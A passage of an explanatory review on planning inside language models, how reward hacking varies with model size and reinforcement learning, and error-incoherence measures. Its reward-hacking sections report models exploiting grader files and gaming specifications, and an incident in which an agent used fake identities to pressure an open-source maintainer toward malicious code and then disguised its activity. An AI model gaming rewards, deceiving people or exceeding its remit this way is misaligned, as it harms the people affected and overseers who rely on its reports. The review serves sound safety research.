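Hanna and Ameisen also tested a case that other researchers had counted as planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe could often predict, from activity at the end of the prompt, which of four common animals Llama-3-8B would choose. The researchers then used activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another, as Jenner and colleagues did with the chess network. For example, they copied the activity at the last token of a prompt that had led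 to a fox into a run that had led to a rabbit. In every model they tested, the animal from the copied run appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the original animal did not change. The patch covered only one position, so the choice could have depended on earlier parts of the prompt. Even so, the information the probe found mostly did not determine the animal.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

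To test both conditions at once, Hanna and Ameisen used nouns that determine whether the word before them is "a" or "an". Given the text "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant", where "an" is correct only because of the noun that follows. They collected 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 required "a" and 105 required "an". A model that always chose "a" would score 77% without planning.

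They ran the test on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, along with a similar one about verbs. In that test the text was something like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the model had to write "is" if one dog remained and "are" otherwise. All the models were reliable when the common answer, "a" or "are", was correct. The difference was in the rarer answers:

| Parameters | When "an" was correct | When "is" was correct |
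|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always chose "a" | Failed |
| 4 billion | Sometimes chose "an" | Slightly below chance |
| 8 billion | Chose "an" more often | Always right |
| 14 billion | Chose "an" over 80% of the time | Always right |

The smaller models failed the verb test even though they could do the arithmetic, because they did not use the answer to choose the verb before it. When the researchers supplied the verb, even a wrong one, these models still gave the correct number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

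This table records only each model's first choice, so it may miss earlier progress. It would not show a small model becoming steadily more inclined towards "an" while still ranking "a" higher, just as exact matching gives no credit for partly correct sums. To examine what happens inside the models, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity down into many features. Only a few features are active at any time, and ideally each corresponds to one concept.

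In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the article. They fed into features that promote the word "accountant", which fed into features that promote "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had such planning features, but far fewer were active when these models wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". The two smallest models seldom had any active.

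When Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero, the models became less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the planning features made much difference where "a" was correct, which makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs the plan only to override it.

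A simpler explanation is that the feature for "accountant" raises the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. The researchers tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. Most of the effect disappeared, so it must run mostly through the intermediate features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case it would not need to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where the models behaved similarly.

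I find the evidence for planning one word ahead fairly convincing in these two tests, but it did not extend to a third. In Spanish, a model has to choose between "el" and "la" to match the noun that follows. No Qwen-3 model chose "la" more than 60% of the time when it was correct. Few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. This may be because Qwen-3 is less capable in Spanish, but the format was almost the same as in the English test, so a general ability to plan for the next noun should have helped.

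### Planning a rhyme

Researchers use rhyming couplets to test whether a model plans a whole line ahead. Before the Qwen-3 study, researchers at Anthropic examined how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

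When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They also inserted features for unrelated words into 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. A first line about moonlight, for instance, led to a second about the path of "a lone white rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen based their definition on these results, which meet both of its conditions. However, 25 poems is a small sample, and outsiders cannot look inside Claude to repeat the experiment.

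The Qwen-3 models showed much less planning. The largest one that Hanna and Ameisen could examine with transcoders had 14 billion parameters and produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. It seemed to plan little of the second line's ending before starting the line. As the line neared its end, features that detect this became active and directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound it had to match. A human poet could also write most of a line before looking for a rhyme.

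To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features influenced the ending. To test backward planning, the researchers took the line a model had written during this intervention, removed its last word, and compared it with the line the model would have written without the intervention. If the model had been preparing for the new rhyme, its new line should have been easier to finish with that rhyme. But with the new sound still boosted, the models were equally likely to reach the new rhyme from either line.

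The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", a few words before they wrote it. Boosting these features while a model was writing an ordinary story sometimes produced a whole phrase leading up to the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". This happened more often in larger models. However, few attempts produced coherent text that both contained the word and prepared for it, and the results depended heavily on how strongly the researchers boosted the features.

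### Information that most models do not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) directly compared probing and patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Google Gemma-3 and Meta Llama-3 families. They wanted to find out whether the line break contains information about the coming rhyme, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and whether the model uses that information.

They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe on activity at the line break did much better than one on activity at the first word after it. If information about a future word simply built up as the word got closer, the second probe should have done better. In ordinary text, probes did get worse with distance, and at eight tokens ahead (about the average distance to the rhyme) they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The advantage of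 the line break grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clearly above zero in the largest models but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters.

The probe results alone don't establish that planning emerges with scale in all three families, though they seem to suggest it. The line break comes just after the rhyming word, so a model that attends to that word will carry some information about it forward, whether or not it uses that information later.

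Ma and Rui used activation patching on pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different rhymes, such as first lines ending in "silent doom" and "silent dread". They ran the model on the "dread" prompt, copied its activity at one position and one layer into the run on the "doom" prompt, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "dread". In one successful case, the line ended with "a creaking bed".

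In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. Patching the last word of the first line worked well in the early layers but abruptly stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The model evidently moves the rhyme information from the last word to the line break at about that depth. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. Patching the last word redirected most of the rhymes, so these models appear to retrieve the rhyme information from that word when they produce the rhyme. This fits what Hanna and Ameisen saw in the smaller Qwen models.

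Within the Gemma family, the mechanism appeared only in the largest model. Smaller models carried information about the rhyme at the line break but did not rely on it. The probe's advantage there was already present at 1 billion parameters, yet patching the line break never redirected a rhyme at 4 or 12 billion.

The move in Gemma-3-27B depends mainly on five attention heads in two layers. Patching the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing, but patching all five redirected 46% of rhymes, and a stricter version of the test gave 57%. Baherwani and colleagues also found that no single head was enough to produce the simple capabilities they studied. If several heads must work together before any is useful, the mechanism could plausibly appear suddenly during training. Ma and Rui studied only finished models, so they could not tell whether it did.

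The 63% figure comes from just five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. A confidence interval that allows for this variation runs from 48% to 78%. The contrast between the models is much more certain, because the other models' results were close to zero and a separate test with steering vectors showed the same pattern. The contrast is harder to interpret. The patching tests measured only whether the final word changed, so they test for forward planning, but not whether Gemma prepares for the rhyme in the middle of the line. The model might store only the sound to match at the line break and choose an actual word much later.

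It is also unclear why only Gemma-3-27B works this way. Size alone cannot explain it, since Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are both larger. The families differ in architecture and training data, and Ma and Rui do not know which difference matters. The result could also be due to chance, because each model comes from a single training run, and small transformers of the same size can learn different rules from the same data. A developer who had studied only Llama-3 would have had no reason to expect the mechanism in a model with 27 billion parameters.

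### From planned words to planned consequences

A model that writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant" is choosing an earlier word to suit a later one. But the later word comes immediately afterwards, the only options are "a" and "an", and the plan ends once the model has written the noun. None of these experiments depends on what happens after someone reads the text. To choose by long-term consequences, a model would have to represent an outcome in the world, such as a user agreeing to a purchase, and that representation would have to shape the steps it took towards that outcome.

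Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions could apply to that case. Researchers would change the represented outcome and see whether the model's earlier actions changed to suit the new one. The representation would be hard to find, because a goal need not correspond to any one word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing what caused it. Few researchers have tried this, and open transcoders for large models are scarce. Patching doesn't need transcoders, but it needs pairs of situations that differ in the model's goal and little else, and these are much harder to write than couplets.

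The results also show little sign of a general planner. The same Qwen-3 model could plan for an English article, did worse with a Spanish one and could barely plan a couplet, and the successful cases used different circuits. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn each kind of planning separately, depending on how much it lowers the training loss and how much capacity the model has. If so, larger models may accumulate many narrow planning abilities without a mechanism that works for any goal. That would be quite different from the optimisation that worries Steinhardt, which can direct a wide range of actions towards a single goal.

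How a model is trained may affect planning as much as its size does. During next-token prediction, the model always sees the true text, so a model that hasn't prepared for "accountant" is still given "an" and can predict the noun from there. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output, so if it writes "a", it has to finish the sentence from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained on their own output may therefore face more pressure to plan.

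## How reward hacking changes with model size and training

Evidence about planning inside language models comes from a few models choosing between "a" and "an" and finishing couplets. Researchers have measured reward hacking in many more systems because it is visible in a model's behaviour. Steinhardt also expected reward hacking to become more likely as optimisation power grows. A steady rise with scale would be some evidence of emergent optimisation, but so far reward hacking has risen in some studies and fallen in others.

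### Larger agents on a simulated highway

Pan and colleagues were the first to study systematically how reward hacking depends on optimisation power. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated settings: cars on a highway, a government responding to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these settings, trained each agent on one of them, and then scored its behaviour by the intended reward. Depending on the setting, the largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

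Larger networks scored lower on the intended reward for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, the drop was sudden and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

The clearest case is a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car before it merged, so nobody on the highway had to brake. To see why this pays, suppose (with invented numbers) that there are 20 cars on a 5 km stretch of highway and one car waiting to join:

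| | Car merges | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 25 m/s | 28 m/s |
| Speed of the merging car | 25 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed | 25 m/s | 26.7 m/s |
| Average journey, if the stopped car takes 30 minutes | 200 seconds | 256 seconds |

The proxy improves by 7% while the average journey gets 28% longer.

Four of the nine proxies measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a lower intended reward in larger networks. The other five measured a different quantity (such as speed in place of journey time) or covered only part of the road, and four of these led to a lower intended reward in larger networks. Nine hand-written rewards are too few to show that wrong weights are generally less harmful than the other flaws.

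The COVID agent comes closest to choosing by long-term consequences. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before hospitals showed much strain, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as reward hacking only because the intended reward also included the political harm of acting before the public could see a reason to. Someone who gave that harm little weight might think the larger network had governed better.

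At the phase transitions, the proxy reward rose rapidly as the intended reward fell. In Steinhardt's example of deception, by contrast, the average rating stays smooth. The jump in proxy reward suggests that a higher-scoring policy was already available to the smaller networks but that they had missed it. Stopping a car is easy, so the hard part was probably finding the policy during training.

Increasing model size and training for longer could also have different effects under the same proxy reward. One Atari proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks trained on it did not end up with a lower intended reward, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, the intended reward rose and then fell.

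All of these were small networks that learned one task from scratch, using only a flawed reward. The experiments show that a sudden change is possible, but we can't infer from them how common it would be in a language model, which begins with broad knowledge of the world and usually receives some training in how to behave.

### Smooth over-optimisation of learned rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found smooth curves where Pan and colleagues had found jumps. Gao's team studied reward models, the networks that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. A reward model is a proxy for those preferences, because its predictions are sometimes wrong. Having people judge every answer would have been expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward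 models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its ratings. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the large one's ratings, which represented the intended reward.

The intended reward rose, peaked and then fell as optimisation continued. One way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the proxy rates highest. For this method, the curve had the form

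$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce that benefit. For reinforcement learning, the formula was $R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$.

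With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the intended reward peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At $d = 3$, the best of about 22,000, it falls to 0.75. Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation, and the constants changed smoothly with reward model size. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it did not over-optimise more.

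The two results are compatible. A reward model makes many small mistakes across many prompts, so a language model can drift towards them gradually, and averaging over prompts would hide a sudden switch on any one prompt. The highway reward has one large flaw, and a car either merges or doesn't. Whether reward hacking appears gradually may therefore depend as much on the kind of flaw as on the model. Coding tests probably have both kinds, since a program can fit the visible tests slightly too closely or bypass them.

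### Exploits by language models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. Every job had an honest solution, but the working folder also contained shortcuts of the kind that test designers often leave by accident, such as information meant only for the grading program. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman used fixed rules to search each run's log for exploits, and a manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms.

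The benchmark also has harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same available shortcuts. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
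| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on the standard versions, while o3 did so in about one attempt in eight. A model's general capability evidently does not determine how often it uses exploits.

The two DeepSeek models make a more informative comparison because both started from the same pretrained network. Developers trained V3 further mainly on example answers, but trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. Thaman calls the gap between V3's exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero's 13.9% strong evidence about reinforcement learning, but not a clean test of it, because everything after pretraining differed. R1-Zero may exploit more because reinforcement learning taught it to, or because it was not trained on the examples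 of ordinary helpful behaviour that V3 received.

The overall gap is also more trustworthy than the paper's breakdown of it by task type. According to the paper's description of its sample, each model made at most about 275 scored attempts, so V3's 0.6% rate represents one or two exploits. But the paper reports a rate above zero for V3 in each of four task types, which would require at least four exploits.

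In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested how reinforcement learning affects specification gaming, a near-synonym for reward hacking, in four pairs of open models. They built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a customer-service agent can improve its ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording sales that don't count.

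In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning gamed the specification more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. In the pair with the 32% increase, the earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reinforcement-trained models. DeepSeek's R1 gamed the specification 56% more often than V3, a far smaller difference than the roughly 23-fold one between V3 and R1-Zero in Thaman's test. These two figures don't contradict each other, because the settings differ and R1 had extra training on examples and preferences that R1-Zero lacked, but they show that a single ratio is a poor guide to the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

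The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The reinforcement learning included a lot of code, so this difference fits the idea that models learn exploits, or habits that lead to them, in training and reuse them in similar tasks. Ability also played a part, because the earlier models had trouble getting far enough to exploit anything in some of the more complicated settings.

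Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much models reasoned before answering. All six models tested this way gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. Extra reasoning therefore seems to have a weaker effect than extra reinforcement learning.

### Stronger coding agents with smaller gaps

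SpecBench, the benchmark from the lookup-table compiler example, seems to show the opposite trend. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the score on visible tests minus the score on hidden tests, and this gap was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores.

Every model's visible score was close to 100%, so a larger gap between the visible and hidden scores mostly reflects a lower hidden score. The finding is therefore that stronger models write programs that work better, which is unsurprising. It does not mean that weaker models search harder for flaws in the tests.

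In a typical example, an agent built an SQL database, a program that answers queries about tables of data, and wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering. Each piece worked alone, and the program passed every visible test, but it passed only 35% of the hidden ones because the pieces could not share information about column names. This counts as reward hacking, but it is very weak evidence of optimisation power, since hill-climbing on the visible tests would produce such a program.

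The gap was larger on larger projects, with its 90th percentile rising by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs. Showing agents more tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combine features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler, apparently because the agents struggled to satisfy so many conflicting demands at once.

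### Exploits that take several games to find

An agent may also need time to come across a flaw. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, placed language models in text games such as Wordle and gave them access to simulated files, some of which offered an unfair advantage, such as the answer to the puzzle. Because the researchers had planted every exploit, a program could record exactly when a model used one.

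In one experiment, three models each played 20 series of ten Wordle games, with access to all the earlier games in a series. They often played several games before their first exploit, but after that they almost always exploited the game again. Some of this persistence is expected, because a model that has found the answer file can go straight to it next time. The persistence still matters for testing because, as with Pass@K, a low exploit rate in single games can become a high one over a series.

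No parameters changed during these games, so the change in behaviour came entirely from the model's context. Researchers who compare models of different sizes on short tasks could miss an exploit that all the models would eventually find.

Roth and colleagues found, as Thaman did, that harder tasks generally led to more exploits. Telling models not to cheat made exploits less common but did not eliminate them. Pressure had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models exploited less when told that their existence depended on winning.

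A model's rate for one kind of exploit did little to predict its rate for another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the planted answer in 2% of series but used a bug in the game's code in 36%. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, secretly read its opponent's instructions in 60% of series, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Opening the answer file counts as an exploit by itself, so the figures may include some models that were only exploring the files.

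### Why the results conflict

A model that exploits a flaw has usually found honest work too difficult or too slow, come across the flaw, and been willing to use it. The exploit rate is roughly the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes the one before:

$$P(\text{exploit}) = P(\text{need}) \times P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{use})$$

These invented figures show how the three can combine:

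| | Need | Find | Use | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3% |
| Medium model | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Large model | 5% | 90% | 50% | 2% |
| Large model, harder tasks | 40% | 90% | 50% | 18% |
| Large model, harder tasks, safety training | 40% | 90% | 5% | 2% |

In the first three rows, the rate rises and then falls with model size, although all three models are equally likely to use a flaw once they have found it. The large model appears safer than the medium one only because it rarely needs a shortcut. The last row has the same rate as the third, but for a different reason.

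Each study changed only some of these quantities. Thaman's harder tasks mainly increased the need, and exploit rates rose in all 13 models, although the increases for the Claude models that started at zero were too small to be individually reliable. Thaman also protected the grading files and tightened the checks, which made flaws harder to find and use. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed. Instructions not to cheat affect willingness. Reinforcement learning can raise both the ability to find a flaw and the willingness to use it. Safety training can lower that willingness without removing the ability.

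*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that every model in the institute's tests of hacking skills sometimes tried to break the rules of a task. More capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. The institute concludes that the details of training, including safety training, substantially shape this behaviour. The measured rates are minimum estimates because another language model detected the attempts and may have missed some.

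Very few of the studies vary size alone. The closest comparisons are between a model and its "mini" version, and their results conflict. In Thaman's benchmark, o3 had a higher exploit rate than o3-mini (11.8% against 7.1%). In the text games, GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower rate than GPT-5.4-mini (8.5% against 10%), a difference of only a handful of series. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, and their training may also differ. A proper test would train language models of several sizes in the same way and on the same flawed reward, as Pan and colleagues did with simulated agents, and then measure need, discovery and willingness separately.

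### Fake accounts in a real test

In 2023, Steinhardt imagined a future system using sockpuppet accounts, which are fake online identities run by a single operator. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a model doing this in July 2026, during a test in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

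The test conditions were unusual. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to keep their attacks off the live internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. That would have given it more reason to look for a way round them, but agents also broke the rules in other runs where they had the information they needed.

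This looks more like optimisation than anything in SpecBench. The agent took steps that were useful only for what they might allow later, used a wide range of actions, and adjusted when it met an obstacle. Unlike in the compiler run, no outside search program ranked its attempts. The agent's behaviour also fits Steinhardt's forecast that deception and optimisation would both lead to reward hacking, since it used deception as a means to an end without being asked to. The scheme failed and earned nothing, so strictly it was only an attempt at reward hacking.

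It is less clear what the agent thought it was doing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A mistaken belief that everything was simulated therefore does not fully explain the attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

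The incident provides almost no evidence about the effect of scale. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 went beyond its remit in nine of 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models never did so in their combined 44 runs. If those runs were evenly divided, each model had about nine, and a model as prone to this as Mythos 5 would have had about a 12% chance of never doing it. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most importantly, the seven models differed in training as well as capability, and nobody ran a smaller model trained in the same way as Mythos 5.

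Later results don't settle the direction either. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training could have made the newer models less willing to misbehave even as they became more capable. They could also have been more aware of being tested, in which case the lower rate may not hold outside tests. However, AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Comparing newer models with older ones is also a poor way to measure the effect of size, because developers change many things between releases.

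### From test settings to ordinary use

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed how well such findings carry over to the real world. They rated 19 studies of eight worrying properties, including reward hacking. For each study, three members of the team judged whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold elsewhere.

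The review rates the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", meaning that the findings point towards reward hacking but have serious limitations. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the behaviour. The rating is based on only two studies, and none of the 19 studies in the review scored highly on whether its results would hold elsewhere. The review is already dated, since it covers models released up to mid-2025. Its search ended in August 2025, so it does not include the 2026 experiments.

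Asking the same three questions of the newer work reveals weaknesses. SpecBench's gap includes both exploits and ordinary failures to build a working program. Most of the eight specification-gaming settings make the exploit easy to carry out, which suits comparisons between weak and strong models but may miss subtler exploits that only a strong model could find. The text games contain planted flaws, and Thaman's agents had no internet access. The Mythos 5 incident involved real people, which is rare in this field, but it happened with safeguards off, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

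These differences from ordinary use could bias the results in either direction. Planted flaws and nearly impossible tasks could make exploits more common than in normal work, while short tasks could make them rarer because the agent has less time to find a flaw. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or, like Mythos 5, treat real people as part of the exercise.

The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to real use. Thaman's 13.9%, for example, is not an estimate of how often a coding assistant cheats its users. Comparisons within a study are more reliable because both conditions are tested in the same artificial setting, and they are more convincing when unrelated settings give the same result. Harder tasks raised exploit rates in both office-style jobs and text games, and in every before-and-after pair, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited more.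 The results for model size are not as consistent.

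## Whether larger models pursue goals more consistently

An exploit rate measures how often a model misbehaves, but not whether its misbehaviour serves a single goal. If larger models are becoming optimisers, they should pursue the same goal across repeated attempts and when the situation changes. Two research programmes have tested this. In one, researchers give models the same task many times and find that larger models' mistakes are sometimes less consistent. In the other, researchers ask models to choose between pairs of outcomes and find that larger models' choices are more consistent with one another.

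### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent systems behave less like optimisers of a single goal. His evidence was a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey mostly measured people's impressions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, measured the errors of language models directly.

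They put each question to the same model at least 30 times. The model's average answer may be some distance from the correct one, which is its bias, and its individual answers may scatter around that average, which is its variance. With suitable measures of distance, the two add up to the total error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the mark of a model that consistently pursues the wrong result, and variance as the mark of a "hot mess" that pursues nothing in particular. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions $i$ in a set:

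$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

At 0, a model makes the same mistakes every time. At 1, none of its mistakes are systematic. Because this is a ratio, it can rise while a model improves in every respect, as in this invented example:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias squared | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
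| Error-incoherence | 25% | 50% |

The larger model has a quarter of the smaller model's error, and its answers vary less. Its error-incoherence is still twice as high, because its bias fell by a larger proportion than its variance.

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's remaining error that comes from variance rather than bias, so a model can score high on it while behaving very consistently overall. For this reason RobertM (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, calls the measure uninteresting. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 100%, which RobertM does not find reassuring. A co-author of the paper replied in the comments that such a model would still be safer than one with the two values swapped, because its errors would not pursue the same wrong goal in every run.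 The team also conceded that the word "incoherence", which the paper originally used on its own, had caused confusion.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), fixed real software bugs, and answered questions about AI safety. The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones got more answers right.

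Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts into those with more reasoning than its median for that question and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning. Repairs that took more actions than the median showed the same pattern.

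This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) points out that a long chain of reasoning could perhaps justify more of the answer options than a short one, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models. A model may also reason for longer because it is already split between two options. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. That result is hard to explain if length itself is the cause.

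Averaging ten attempts reduced the variance to about a tenth of that of a single attempt, as theory predicts. Agents often cannot average their attempts, because actions such as sending an email cannot be undone.

### Easy and hard questions

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they used, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, where it became the larger obstacle to further improvement.

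On the hardest questions, Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar result, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on MMLU. RobertM notes that for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the last. The paper's abstract emphasises the settings where larger models were more incoherent. In its revised summary, the team calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which fits the results better.

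### A ratio that rises with accuracy

A more basic problem is that the ratio tends to rise whenever a model gets more answers right. In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, traced this to how the main version of the measure averages answers. It averages the logarithms of probabilities, and if each attempt is a single letter, nearly all the weight goes to the model's most common answer. When that answer is correct, the bias disappears and the whole error counts as variance. They applied the published code to invented sets of nine attempts at a question:

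| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores as more incoherent than one that answers at random.

Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with the Brier score, but it has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Then

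$$\text{bias}^2 = 2(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{error} = 2(1-p)$$

and variance divided by error is exactly $p$. In this simple case, error-incoherence is just another name for accuracy.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data for the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions using four other measures, including how often two attempts give different answers and how often a model misses a question it usually answers correctly. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and the same was true on GPQA. These measures also depend on accuracy, but in the opposite direction, because a model that is always right always gives the same answer. On these measures, larger models answer more consistently, but a model could become more consistent simply by learning more facts.

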